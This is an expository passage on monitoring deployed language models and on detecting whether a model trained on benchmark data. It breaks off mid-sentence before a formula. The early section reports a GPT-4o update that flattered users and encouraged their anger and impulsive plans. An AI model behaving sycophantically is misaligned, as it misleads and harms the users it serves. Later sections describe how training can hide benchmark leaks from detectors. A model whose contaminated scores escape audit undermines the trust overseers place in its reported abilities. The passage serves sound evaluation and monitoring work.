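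Monitoring also avoids the problem of secret training data, because the team compares how the system is doing this week with how it did last week, and has records of both. The team has to watch for usage drift, a change in what users ask, and model drift, a change in how the system answers the same input.

### Three incidents that got past the tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The updated model did well on OpenAI's test sets, and a small group of users who tried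 it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no launch test for sycophancy, released the update anyway.

OpenAI then watched early use and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This quick response counts in favour of monitoring. But the trial with a small group of users was also a form of monitoring, based on real requests, and its results were misleading. A larger trial would probably have been misleading too, because people's ratings were a poor measure of whether the model was good for them.

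Anthropic's incident that summer unfolded more slowly. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the software that runs the company's Claude models. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August made this misrouting far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

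Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score on a whole task barely changes. Users began complaining in early August, but these complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. The bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

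In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls under 25 words, and final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more.

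Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at the medium setting, and Anthropic had accepted this in return for speed. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the deletion bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Several weeks of testing found no harm from the length limits, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected the API, through which developers use the model directly, so a test of the model alone would have found none of these problems.

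| Change | Began | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | 4–5 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, later on some platforms | 30 or more |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Discarded tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–17 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
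| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These incidents are good evidence that careful companies release products with faults that their tests miss. They are weaker evidence for monitoring, because both of Anthropic's investigations began with complaints rather than an automated alarm. Better tests would also have helped. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, which its published rules discouraged, and a broader evaluation did detect the effect of the length limits. The incidents also can't show what share of faults gets past testing, because a fault that a test catches never becomes an incident.

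### Choosing a period to compare with

Comparing current traffic with recent traffic is difficult because usage changes constantly for harmless reasons. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal requests rise from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they had dropped sharply two days later.

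A monitor that compared each day with the day before would raise an alarm every Saturday. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays solves that problem, but doing the same for tax season requires data from the year before, when the product may have had a different model and different users. For yearly events, it is probably easier to keep a calendar and have someone check whether it explains an alarm.

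A monitor's reference period can also contain the fault. If a team had set up a monitor in mid-August 2025, its baseline would have included the misrouted requests. The monitor might have detected the jump on 29 August, but not the fault that began on 5 August. It helps to keep a fixed set of prompts with stored answers from a version that people have checked, because those answers do not change with the service.

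### Measuring usage without reading conversations

To measure usage drift, a team first has to sort conversations into categories without having staff read through private messages. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, describes how the system works. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio discards groups with few users or few conversations (fewer than 50, for instance), and another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. Analysts can then compare the size of each group from one week to the next.

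Discarding small groups protects people with unusual requests, but it also hides new uses while they are rare. With a cut-off of 50 in a sample of a million conversations, a new kind of request goes unseen until it makes up one conversation in 20,000. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, also acknowledges that personal details could survive if several stages fail on the same conversation, and that even a summary of a group could reveal something sensitive about a community.

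Microsoft uses a fixed list of categories instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which monitors an assistant in office software with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift gives each request 21 labels, and only these labels leave the secure system. A model assigns 17 of them, such as the user's intent, tone and subject, and software measures the other four, such as language and length.

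For each respect, ProxyDrift compares the shares in real traffic, $P$, with the shares in a test set, $O$. It first calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no category in common:

$$d(P,O) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_i\left(p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + o_i \ln\frac{o_i}{m_i}\right)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+o_i}{2}$$

A distance of 0.12 is hard to interpret by itself, so the system shuffles the test set's shares among the categories many times and calculates the shuffled versions' average distance from real traffic, $\bar d$. The alignment score is $1 - d/\bar d$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose 60% of users want a Word file, 30% a spreadsheet and 10% a PDF, while the test set's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is 0.125 and the shuffled average is 0.296, so the alignment score is 0.58. The overall score is a weighted average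 of the 21 results. Experts choose the weights, and respects that largely repeat one another count for less.

Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284 when compared with a week of traffic from April 2026. Levit and colleagues then drew about 1,000 sets of labels with the same statistics as the traffic and had a model turn them into requests. The resulting test set scored 0.917. A judge model also gave the assistant lower marks on the new requests, with accuracy falling from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5, so the old test had probably made the product look better than it was.

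The score of 0.917 is less impressive than it sounds because it measures agreement on the same categories that were used to produce the new set. Even a simpler method that ignored the links between categories scored 0.897. A change that none of the 21 respects captures, such as a new law that users ask about in the usual way, would barely affect the score.

### Grading answers without an answer key

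Measuring what people ask does not show whether the model's answers are good, and live requests come without correct answers to check them against. User ratings are the easiest substitute. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, and that those who respond are mostly unhappy. The GPT-4o update shows the opposite bias, since users approved of answers that were bad for them.

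Ratings are more useful for finding where to look for problems. Levit and colleagues found that Microsoft's assistant got somewhat more thumbs-down ratings on questions about spreadsheets that involved formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was large enough to be convincing alone, but they led engineers to discover that the software was leaving out information about formulas and filters when it passed spreadsheets to the model. After the fix, accuracy on formula questions from public tests rose by 55.6 points.

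Another substitute is the model's own confidence. If a model gives each answer a probability of being right, and those probabilities have been accurate in the past, their average estimates its accuracy. With 600 answers at 90% and 400 at 60%, the estimate is 78%. This requires no labels, but it fails when the facts change, because the model still gives the same probabilities to answers that are now out of date. Naveed and colleagues similarly note that tracking the mix of a model's outputs can reveal a change but can't show that performance has got worse.

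Many teams therefore have a judge model grade the answers. Judges make mistakes, but a team can measure the mistakes on a small sample that people have also graded, and then subtract them. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the judge grades $n$ answers, and people and the judge both grade another $m$. With $\hat Y$ for the judge's grade and $Y$ for the human one (1 for acceptable, 0 for not), the estimate is

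$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

Suppose the judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 300, it approves 30 answers that people reject and rejects 12 that people approve. Its approval rate is too high by 18 in 300, or six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 79%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the 300 answers are a random sample of the same traffic.

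The correction removes the judge's bias, but the estimate is still imprecise if the judge is weak. In this example, the 95% margin is about 4.2 points. The 300 human grades alone would have given a margin of 4.6, so the judge's 10,000 grades added very little. If the judge's only mistakes had been 18 wrong approvals, the margin would have been 2.8 points. Matching that with human grades alone would take more than 800 of them.

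*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the judge's grades by a weight $\lambda$, where zero means ignoring the judge. With a well-chosen weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise. But choosing the weight takes data, and with very few human grades the correction can do worse than ignoring the judge. For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-graded answers for its software.

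The judge can also change, since it is usually a model hosted on a company's servers. If scores fall, either the product got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these cases with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people graded before monitoring began. The current judge keeps regrading these answers. Changes to the product can't affect them, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

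Li tested this by switching the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt for the judge distorted the main monitor as well, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. But if both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes them to the judge, so a real decline in the product could go unnoticed if it began in the same week as a judge update.

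### How many answers it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the share of good answers falls from 80% to 77%. A team that compares a random sample from before the change with one from after it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a test at the 5% level, needs this many answers in each sample:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.8(1-0.8)+0.77(1-0.77)\big]}{(0.8-0.77)^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

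The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the drop is squared in the denominator, halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The same formula helps explain how Anthropic's routing bug escaped notice. Assume that 80% of answers were good and that every misrouted request failed, which is surely too pessimistic. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall share of good answers would have fallen only to 79.4%, and detecting that drop would have taken about 62,000 answers per sample. In the worst hour, the share would have fallen to 67%, and about 180 answers per sample would have been enough. Grading each group of servers separately would have shown a large decline from the first day.

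A team needs far fewer answers if it gives the old and new versions the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, counts only the questions on which the two versions get different results. If nothing has changed, each of these is as likely to be a loss as a gain. In the researchers' experience, a small technical change affects the result on about 10% of questions. At that rate, about 870 questions are enough to detect a three-point drop. A typical outcome would be 57 losses and 30 gains, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in 300 tries.

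Some results change even when the model hasn't, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is handling. Treating every changed answer as a sign of damage will therefore raise many false alarms. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could identify drops as small as 0.3% as real declines.

Pairing requires a fixed set of questions, so it detects model drift but not usage drift. The questions also have to pass through the whole product. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A paired test there could catch routing errors that testing a separate copy of the model would miss.

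### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A team that runs a test at the 5% level every day will get about 18 false alarms a year, since $365 \times 0.05 = 18.25$. Staff soon learn to ignore such alarms. Testing after every new answer is worse. When Li ran a common test this way on data with no change, it eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs.

Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks the results. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that more than 20% of answers are bad. Each bad answer multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each good one multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% are bad, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$. If fewer are bad, the stake shrinks on average.

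Fair bets are unlikely to make anyone rich, and Ville's inequality limits the probability. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that, if nothing is wrong, the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The team therefore raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

If the share of bad answers rises to 30%, the stake grows by about 2% per answer on average and reaches 20 after about 150 answers. For a rise to only 23%, smaller bets work better. Multiplying the stake by 1.15 after each bad answer and by 0.9625 after each good one raises the alarm after about 1,100 answers. A large provider could have a judge grade that many in minutes, but a hospital whose staff grade 50 a day would need about three weeks.

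Nobody knows the normal error rate exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use two bounds. The team calculates a plausible upper bound on the normal error rate from a labelled sample, then updates a plausible lower bound on the current rate as new labels arrive. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the upper bound on the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Changes in traffic that do little harm therefore do not trigger an alarm, as they can with drift statistics that compare only inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a test of this kind with prediction-powered inference, so it needs only a small number of true labels.

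A single sequential test is slow to detect a decline after the system has worked well for a long time, because the stake shrinks month after month and must first recover those losses. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This makes false alarms inevitable, but the team can control how often they happen. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, gives a rule that, with monthly checks at the 5% level, runs for an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. With daily checks, the same calculation guarantees an average of only 20 days. To guarantee an average of a year, a team would have to wait until the stake reached 365 instead of 20 before raising an alarm, which takes about twice as many answers.

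### What monitoring lacks in practice

These methods are more developed in research than in practice. For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked agreed standards, baselines for normal performance, thresholds for action and good sets of correct answers. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found something.

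The report also describes how the necessary information is divided between a model's provider and the organizations that use it. The provider knows when it has changed the model but often can't tell whether an answer helped a patient or a customer. An organization using the model, such as a hospital, can find that out but may not know that the model has changed. Neither can easily get the other's information, because logs contain personal data and contracts often restrict sharing.

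Naveed and colleagues found similar gaps in the 94 sources they reviewed. No source covered a whole system, from incoming data to the effect on users. Serving infrastructure, where Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose, received the least attention, and only two sources monitored concept drift. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested theirs offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested theirs in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors and other sources outside academic research. A hospital choosing a monitoring product will therefore find little independent evidence that the product detects real failures.

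Even an excellent monitor detects a failure only after it has reached users. That is acceptable for forgetful programming agents and stray Thai characters, which a company can fix within days with little lasting harm, but not when a single answer could help someone build a weapon. Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage, but it also leaves fewer answers in which to detect the problem. A fault that takes an hour to detect across the whole service takes about four days to detect at 1% of traffic.

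## Whether an outsider can tell that a model has seen a test

People who want better tests and people who want open training data disagree partly about the technical question of whether an outsider can tell, by querying a model, that it trained on a given benchmark. If outsiders can, nobody needs the training data for that purpose, and an old benchmark stays usable for any model that passes the check. If they can't, they have to keep writing new questions or persuade developers to let someone search the data.

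Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers call the texts that were in the data members and all others non-members. Most methods need the log probability that the model gives to each token of a text the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these log probabilities for a model with downloadable weights. A company that sells access to a closed model may return them only for the model's own answers, or not at all. The auditor can then use only what Cheng and colleagues call black-box methods, which need just the answers.

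### Scoring one text at a time

Training raises the probability of the training texts, so the simplest detector measures how well the model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average loss is

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A low loss suggests that a text was in the model's training data, but stock phrases also have a low loss, even in a text the model hasn't seen. The Zlib method corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, which is smaller for repetitive text.

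Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the tokens that the model rated least likely. Suppose a model that has never seen a ten-token text gives eight of the tokens a log probability of −0.5 and the other two, a rare name and an odd number, −6 and −8. The average over all ten is −1.8, and the average over the lowest 20% is −7. If the model has trained on the text, the two hard tokens might rise to −2 and −3. The overall average then rises by only 0.9, to −0.9, while the Min-K% score rises by 4.5, to −2.5. Min-K% works best when the training data contained an exact copy of the text. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), it works less well when the data contained a paraphrase.

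In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such methods on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They collected texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members) from nine kinds of data, including web pages, code and mathematics problems. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality, and discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data.

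The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Zlib, an old and simple method, had the highest AUC at 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66, and the 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

An AUC of 0.68 is too low to identify individual leaked questions. If the scores of leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions catches only about 16% of leaked ones. On a 500-question test with 50 leaked questions, the detector would flag about eight leaked questions and 22 clean ones.

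GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was an important exception to the average. The better detectors averaged 0.88 on it, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 on web pages, scientific papers, code and chat. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the five best methods averaged 0.97. Shi and colleagues checked whether repetition in the corpus explained the difference and concluded that it didn't. This is encouraging for evaluators because GSM8K is a benchmark, but they can't count on it, since forum questions about mathematics were about as hard to detect as the other kinds of text.

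### Telling the texts apart without the model

The main objection to membership inference is that a detector can appear to work without detecting membership. WikiMIA, an early benchmark for these methods, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. A program that searches for recent dates and names could separate the two groups without querying a model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr called such programs blind baselines and found that they beat published membership attacks.

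Even people who know about this problem can easily run into it. In one set of experiments in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) drew members and non-members from different collections, and a classifier that saw only the text separated them with an AUC of 0.95. They caught the problem because their method includes this check. In OLMo-Detect, the same check gave an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52, so the texts alone reveal almost nothing about membership.

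A mismatch between members and non-members can make a detector look worse as well as better. Shi and colleagues repeated their tests with members drawn at random instead of matched to the non-members. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of Zlib fell by 0.31. So an auditor who doesn't know how the two groups differ can't correct the results by assuming they are all too high.

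The objection also applies to real audits, because an auditor has to choose a score above which to flag a text. To flag only 5% of unseen texts, the auditor needs a sample of texts that the model has certainly not seen and that otherwise resemble the suspect ones. For a benchmark that has been online for years, nobody outside the company has such a sample. Newly written questions are certainly unseen, but they differ in date and probably in style. Without a suitable sample, the auditor doesn't know the false-positive rate and can't tell whether a score is unusually high because the model trained on the text or because the text is easy.

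*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 competition that tried to remove such shortcuts. Entrants had full access to a model's weights and had to detect which source code files it had trained on. Those files came from The Stack Edu, a public collection in the training data of all the models used. The other files came from The Heap, whose makers had removed anything close to that data. The organisers trained a classifier on the words in the files and kept only the files that it put in the wrong group. They then scored the entries on unseen files, using one model that entrants already knew, StarCoder2-3B, and one that they had not worked with, Mellum.

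Only two teams submitted methods. The winner, SERSEM, gives more weight to comments, long names and odd formatting than to predictable syntax, and also examines the model's internal activity. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, while the other entry and the three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

SERSEM's lead is large, and it persisted on the new model. But the members and non-members still came from two collections with different selection rules, and a filter based on words would not remove differences in formatting or layout. SERSEM gives particular weight to formatting and layout, so part of its lead may come from telling the two collections apart rather than from detecting training data. Running it on a model trained on neither collection would show how much.

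### Testing a whole dataset at once

Defenders of outside detection reply that testers can combine weak evidence from many questions, or find a comparison that is fair by construction. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does both by using the order of the questions.

Suppose the authors of a benchmark shuffled its questions before posting the file. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The test takes four steps:

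1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions at random and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $m$ times.
4. Count the shuffled versions with a higher log probability than the published one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score higher}}{1 + m}$$

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$. For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it comes first one time in 100. This false-positive rate holds for any model and any style of question. Every shuffle contains the same questions, so differences in difficulty or date can't cause a false positive, and the auditor doesn't need a set of questions known to be absent from the training data.

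Very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into about 50 blocks. They compare the published order with the average shuffle inside each block, then test whether the average difference is above zero.

To measure how sensitive this is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and planted ten test sets in the data. The seven sets that appeared ten or more times all gave p-values below one in a billion, but none of the three that appeared once gave a significant result. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

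The test also misses questions that entered training one by one from separate web pages, or in a paraphrase, however many copies there were, because it only detects a file that kept its published order. Oren and colleagues applied it to several public models of the time and eight benchmarks. The clearest sign of a leak was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and even that is borderline given that they ran about 40 tests.

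*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except the base version of Gemma. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, groups questions about the same passage together. A model could assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file, because neighbouring questions share names and topics. Gemma's clean result counts against this explanation, but the test's guarantee applies only if the published order was random. Oren and colleagues ask future benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before release and to say that they did.

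CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) measures how a model's predictions on a dataset change when it is first shown another example from that dataset. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) reason that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next one because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised. The auditor computes the average log probability of each question alone, then again with another question from the same dataset placed before it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions that become less probable with the added question. If 450 of 500 questions do, the score is 90%.

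Zawalski and colleagues compared datasets that open models had trained on with datasets published later. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for Zlib. These figures measure how well a method separates whole datasets, so they aren't comparable with the figures for single texts in OLMo-Detect. The two groups also differed in kind, because the training datasets were mostly large collections of text and the later ones included benchmarks, news and websites.

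After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. The score thus reflects familiarity with a type of question. This may be useful to an evaluator who worries about models specialising in one style of exam, but Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a company trained on a particular file.

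### Markers planted before publication

The order of the questions is one example of a random choice that can reveal exposure. If authors make such a choice before publishing a test and a model later favours it, either the model was exposed to that choice or the match is due to chance, and the probability of a chance match is known.

The most familiar marker is a canary string, a long random code that authors put in each file of a benchmark, usually with a request not to train on the file. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, made the practice well known. Developers can search their data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If they don't, an outsider may be able to get the model to output the code. Nobody could guess 32 random characters, so a model that produces them without web access has trained on a page that contained them.

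The page containing the code may have only discussed the benchmark. The absence of the code is even weaker evidence about whether the model has seen the test, because people copy questions to other sites without the code, and a developer can delete the line containing it and keep the rest of the file.

A model that can't recite a code may still assign it a higher probability than it would if it had never seen the code. Suppose authors write 1,000 candidate codes, publish one at random and keep the other 999 secret. If the published code later gets the highest log probability of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. Oren and colleagues cite earlier privacy work by Carlini and colleagues that compares a target sequence with random alternatives in this way.

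Authors could also mark each question separately. They would write two versions, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other secret. A model trained on neither will assign the published version a higher probability in about half of the cases, even if it strongly favors certain styles, because the coin toss doesn't depend on style. If the published version gets the higher probability for 290 of 500 questions, chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in 5,000 tries. Unlike the order test, this would work for questions that leaked one by one.

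Markers must be added before a benchmark is published, so they can't help with benchmarks already online. A developer who rewords the questions before training would also remove most of the markers. They are best at detecting accidents, such as a filter missing a file.

### An audit of the auditing methods

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested how well three dataset-level methods work on real benchmarks and recent models. They used 25 models, including OLMo 2, medical models and a family of Polish ones, for which they knew whether a given dataset had been in the training data.

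One of the three was CoDeC. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, needs a set of texts that the model has certainly not seen, to compare with the suspect set. It computes several membership scores for each text in both sets and trains a simple classifier on some of the texts to combine the scores. It then uses the remaining texts to test whether the suspect set looks more like training data than the unseen set. The third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, is for cases with no unseen set. It trains a small model to write imitations of the suspect texts and uses those for comparison.

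Of 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct. The table below gives the totals for each method, with CoDeC's "uncertain" verdicts counted as wrong. The last column shows how often an auditor would have been right by always answering "not trained on this".

| Method | Correct | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
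| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |

The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because an auditor who always says no never finds a leak, but it shows that the 60% figure means little by itself. LLM Dataset Inference, the best of the three, detected 23 of the 48 cases in which the model had trained on the data.

The method did well on parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, where the seen and unseen texts came from one random split. It also gave the right answer for GSM8K on all three sizes of OLMo 2. But it wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training halves of MMLU and DROP. It had compared these with the official test halves, which Zarzecki and colleagues suggest differ in difficulty or style. This is the blind-baseline problem for whole datasets. The method also missed the training half of MedQA, a medical exam, in all seven medical models.

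Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because a benchmark is too small to train a generator that imitates its texts well. With 2,000 texts per dataset, a classifier could usually tell real texts from imitations by the wording alone. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly the full data, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the seen and unseen halves of a dataset, as expected if it measures familiarity with a type of question.

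Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so a specialist might do better on a particular case. Most of the false alarms could also be avoided fairly easily in future benchmarks if benchmark developers withheld a random half of their questions. This would give them an unseen set that differs from the published half only in exposure. They would have to run the test on their own machines, using models with available log probabilities, because sending the secret half to a company's server would expose it.

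### Traces that reinforcement learning removes

All of these methods look for signs in a model's probabilities that it was trained on a text. Developers now usually finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and successful attempts are reinforced. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning removes these signs.

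Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. The plain loss separated the leaked half from the other half with an AUC of about 0.75. After a short period of reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, the AUC fell to 0.61, and after 156 steps of a longer run it was close to chance. The model still kept most of its advantage, averaging 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no leaked questions.

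When Wang and colleagues continued with ordinary training on clean examples instead of reinforcement learning, the leak stayed detectable. They trace the difference to clipping, a safeguard in reinforcement learning that ignores updates once a token's probability has moved too far in one step. When they switched clipping off, the AUC fell by about two points instead of 14. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so a developer could hide a leak without intending to.

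Wang and colleagues also found that contamination can escape detection without any reinforcement learning afterwards. They took models that could already reason at length and, as the last training step, trained them on benchmark questions with full worked solutions. The average score of one eight-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions, so its confidence hardly differed between those and the ones it had seen. An outside auditor would also lack the worked solutions the model was trained on.

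Questions can also leak during reinforcement learning. This stage doesn't train the model to predict a reference text, so likelihood methods have little to measure. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods performed at about chance. The paper's alternative, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it a different way. A model that was rewarded for one solution method should have trouble switching to another. The detector compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers, and treats a close match as a sign of a leak.

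Self-Critique averaged an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Some of these tests were tiny, such as the one on AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions a year. It had 15 leaked and 15 clean questions, so an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.90. When Shi and colleagues later tried the method on OLMo 2, its AUC averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

These experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters, except for OLMo 2, which had 32 billion. Larger models may retain clearer traces. Still, the results make it unsafe to rely on a likelihood test that finds no contamination if the model has been through reinforcement learning, as nearly all leading models now have.

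### Memorised items, leaked datasets and clean models

An accusation that a model "has seen the test" can mean different things, and the evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The best way to show that a model has memorised an item is still to make it produce something distinctive that was not in the prompt, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This takes no log probabilities, threshold or sample of unseen texts, so it works on closed models. Failing to produce it is weaker evidence that the model has not seen the item, because a model can train on a question without being able to recite it. Two methods that automate the idea, by asking a model to complete a question or to pick the original from several versions, scored an average AUC of 0.49 on OLMo 2, about chance, even though the questions labelled as seen really were in the training data.

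To show that a model was trained on a dataset, an auditor needs a randomised comparison, such as a shuffled question order, a planted random code or a withheld random half of the questions. The false-positive rate is then known, so a small p-value is strong evidence even if no single question stands out. The p-value doesn't measure how many questions leaked or how much they raised the score.

Nobody outside the company can currently show that a model is clean. A test that finds nothing may simply have been too weak, and Shihab and colleagues give a way to estimate how weak. Let $e$ be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. With $m$ suspect items and $n$ items known to be clean, the smallest leaked share that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting is about

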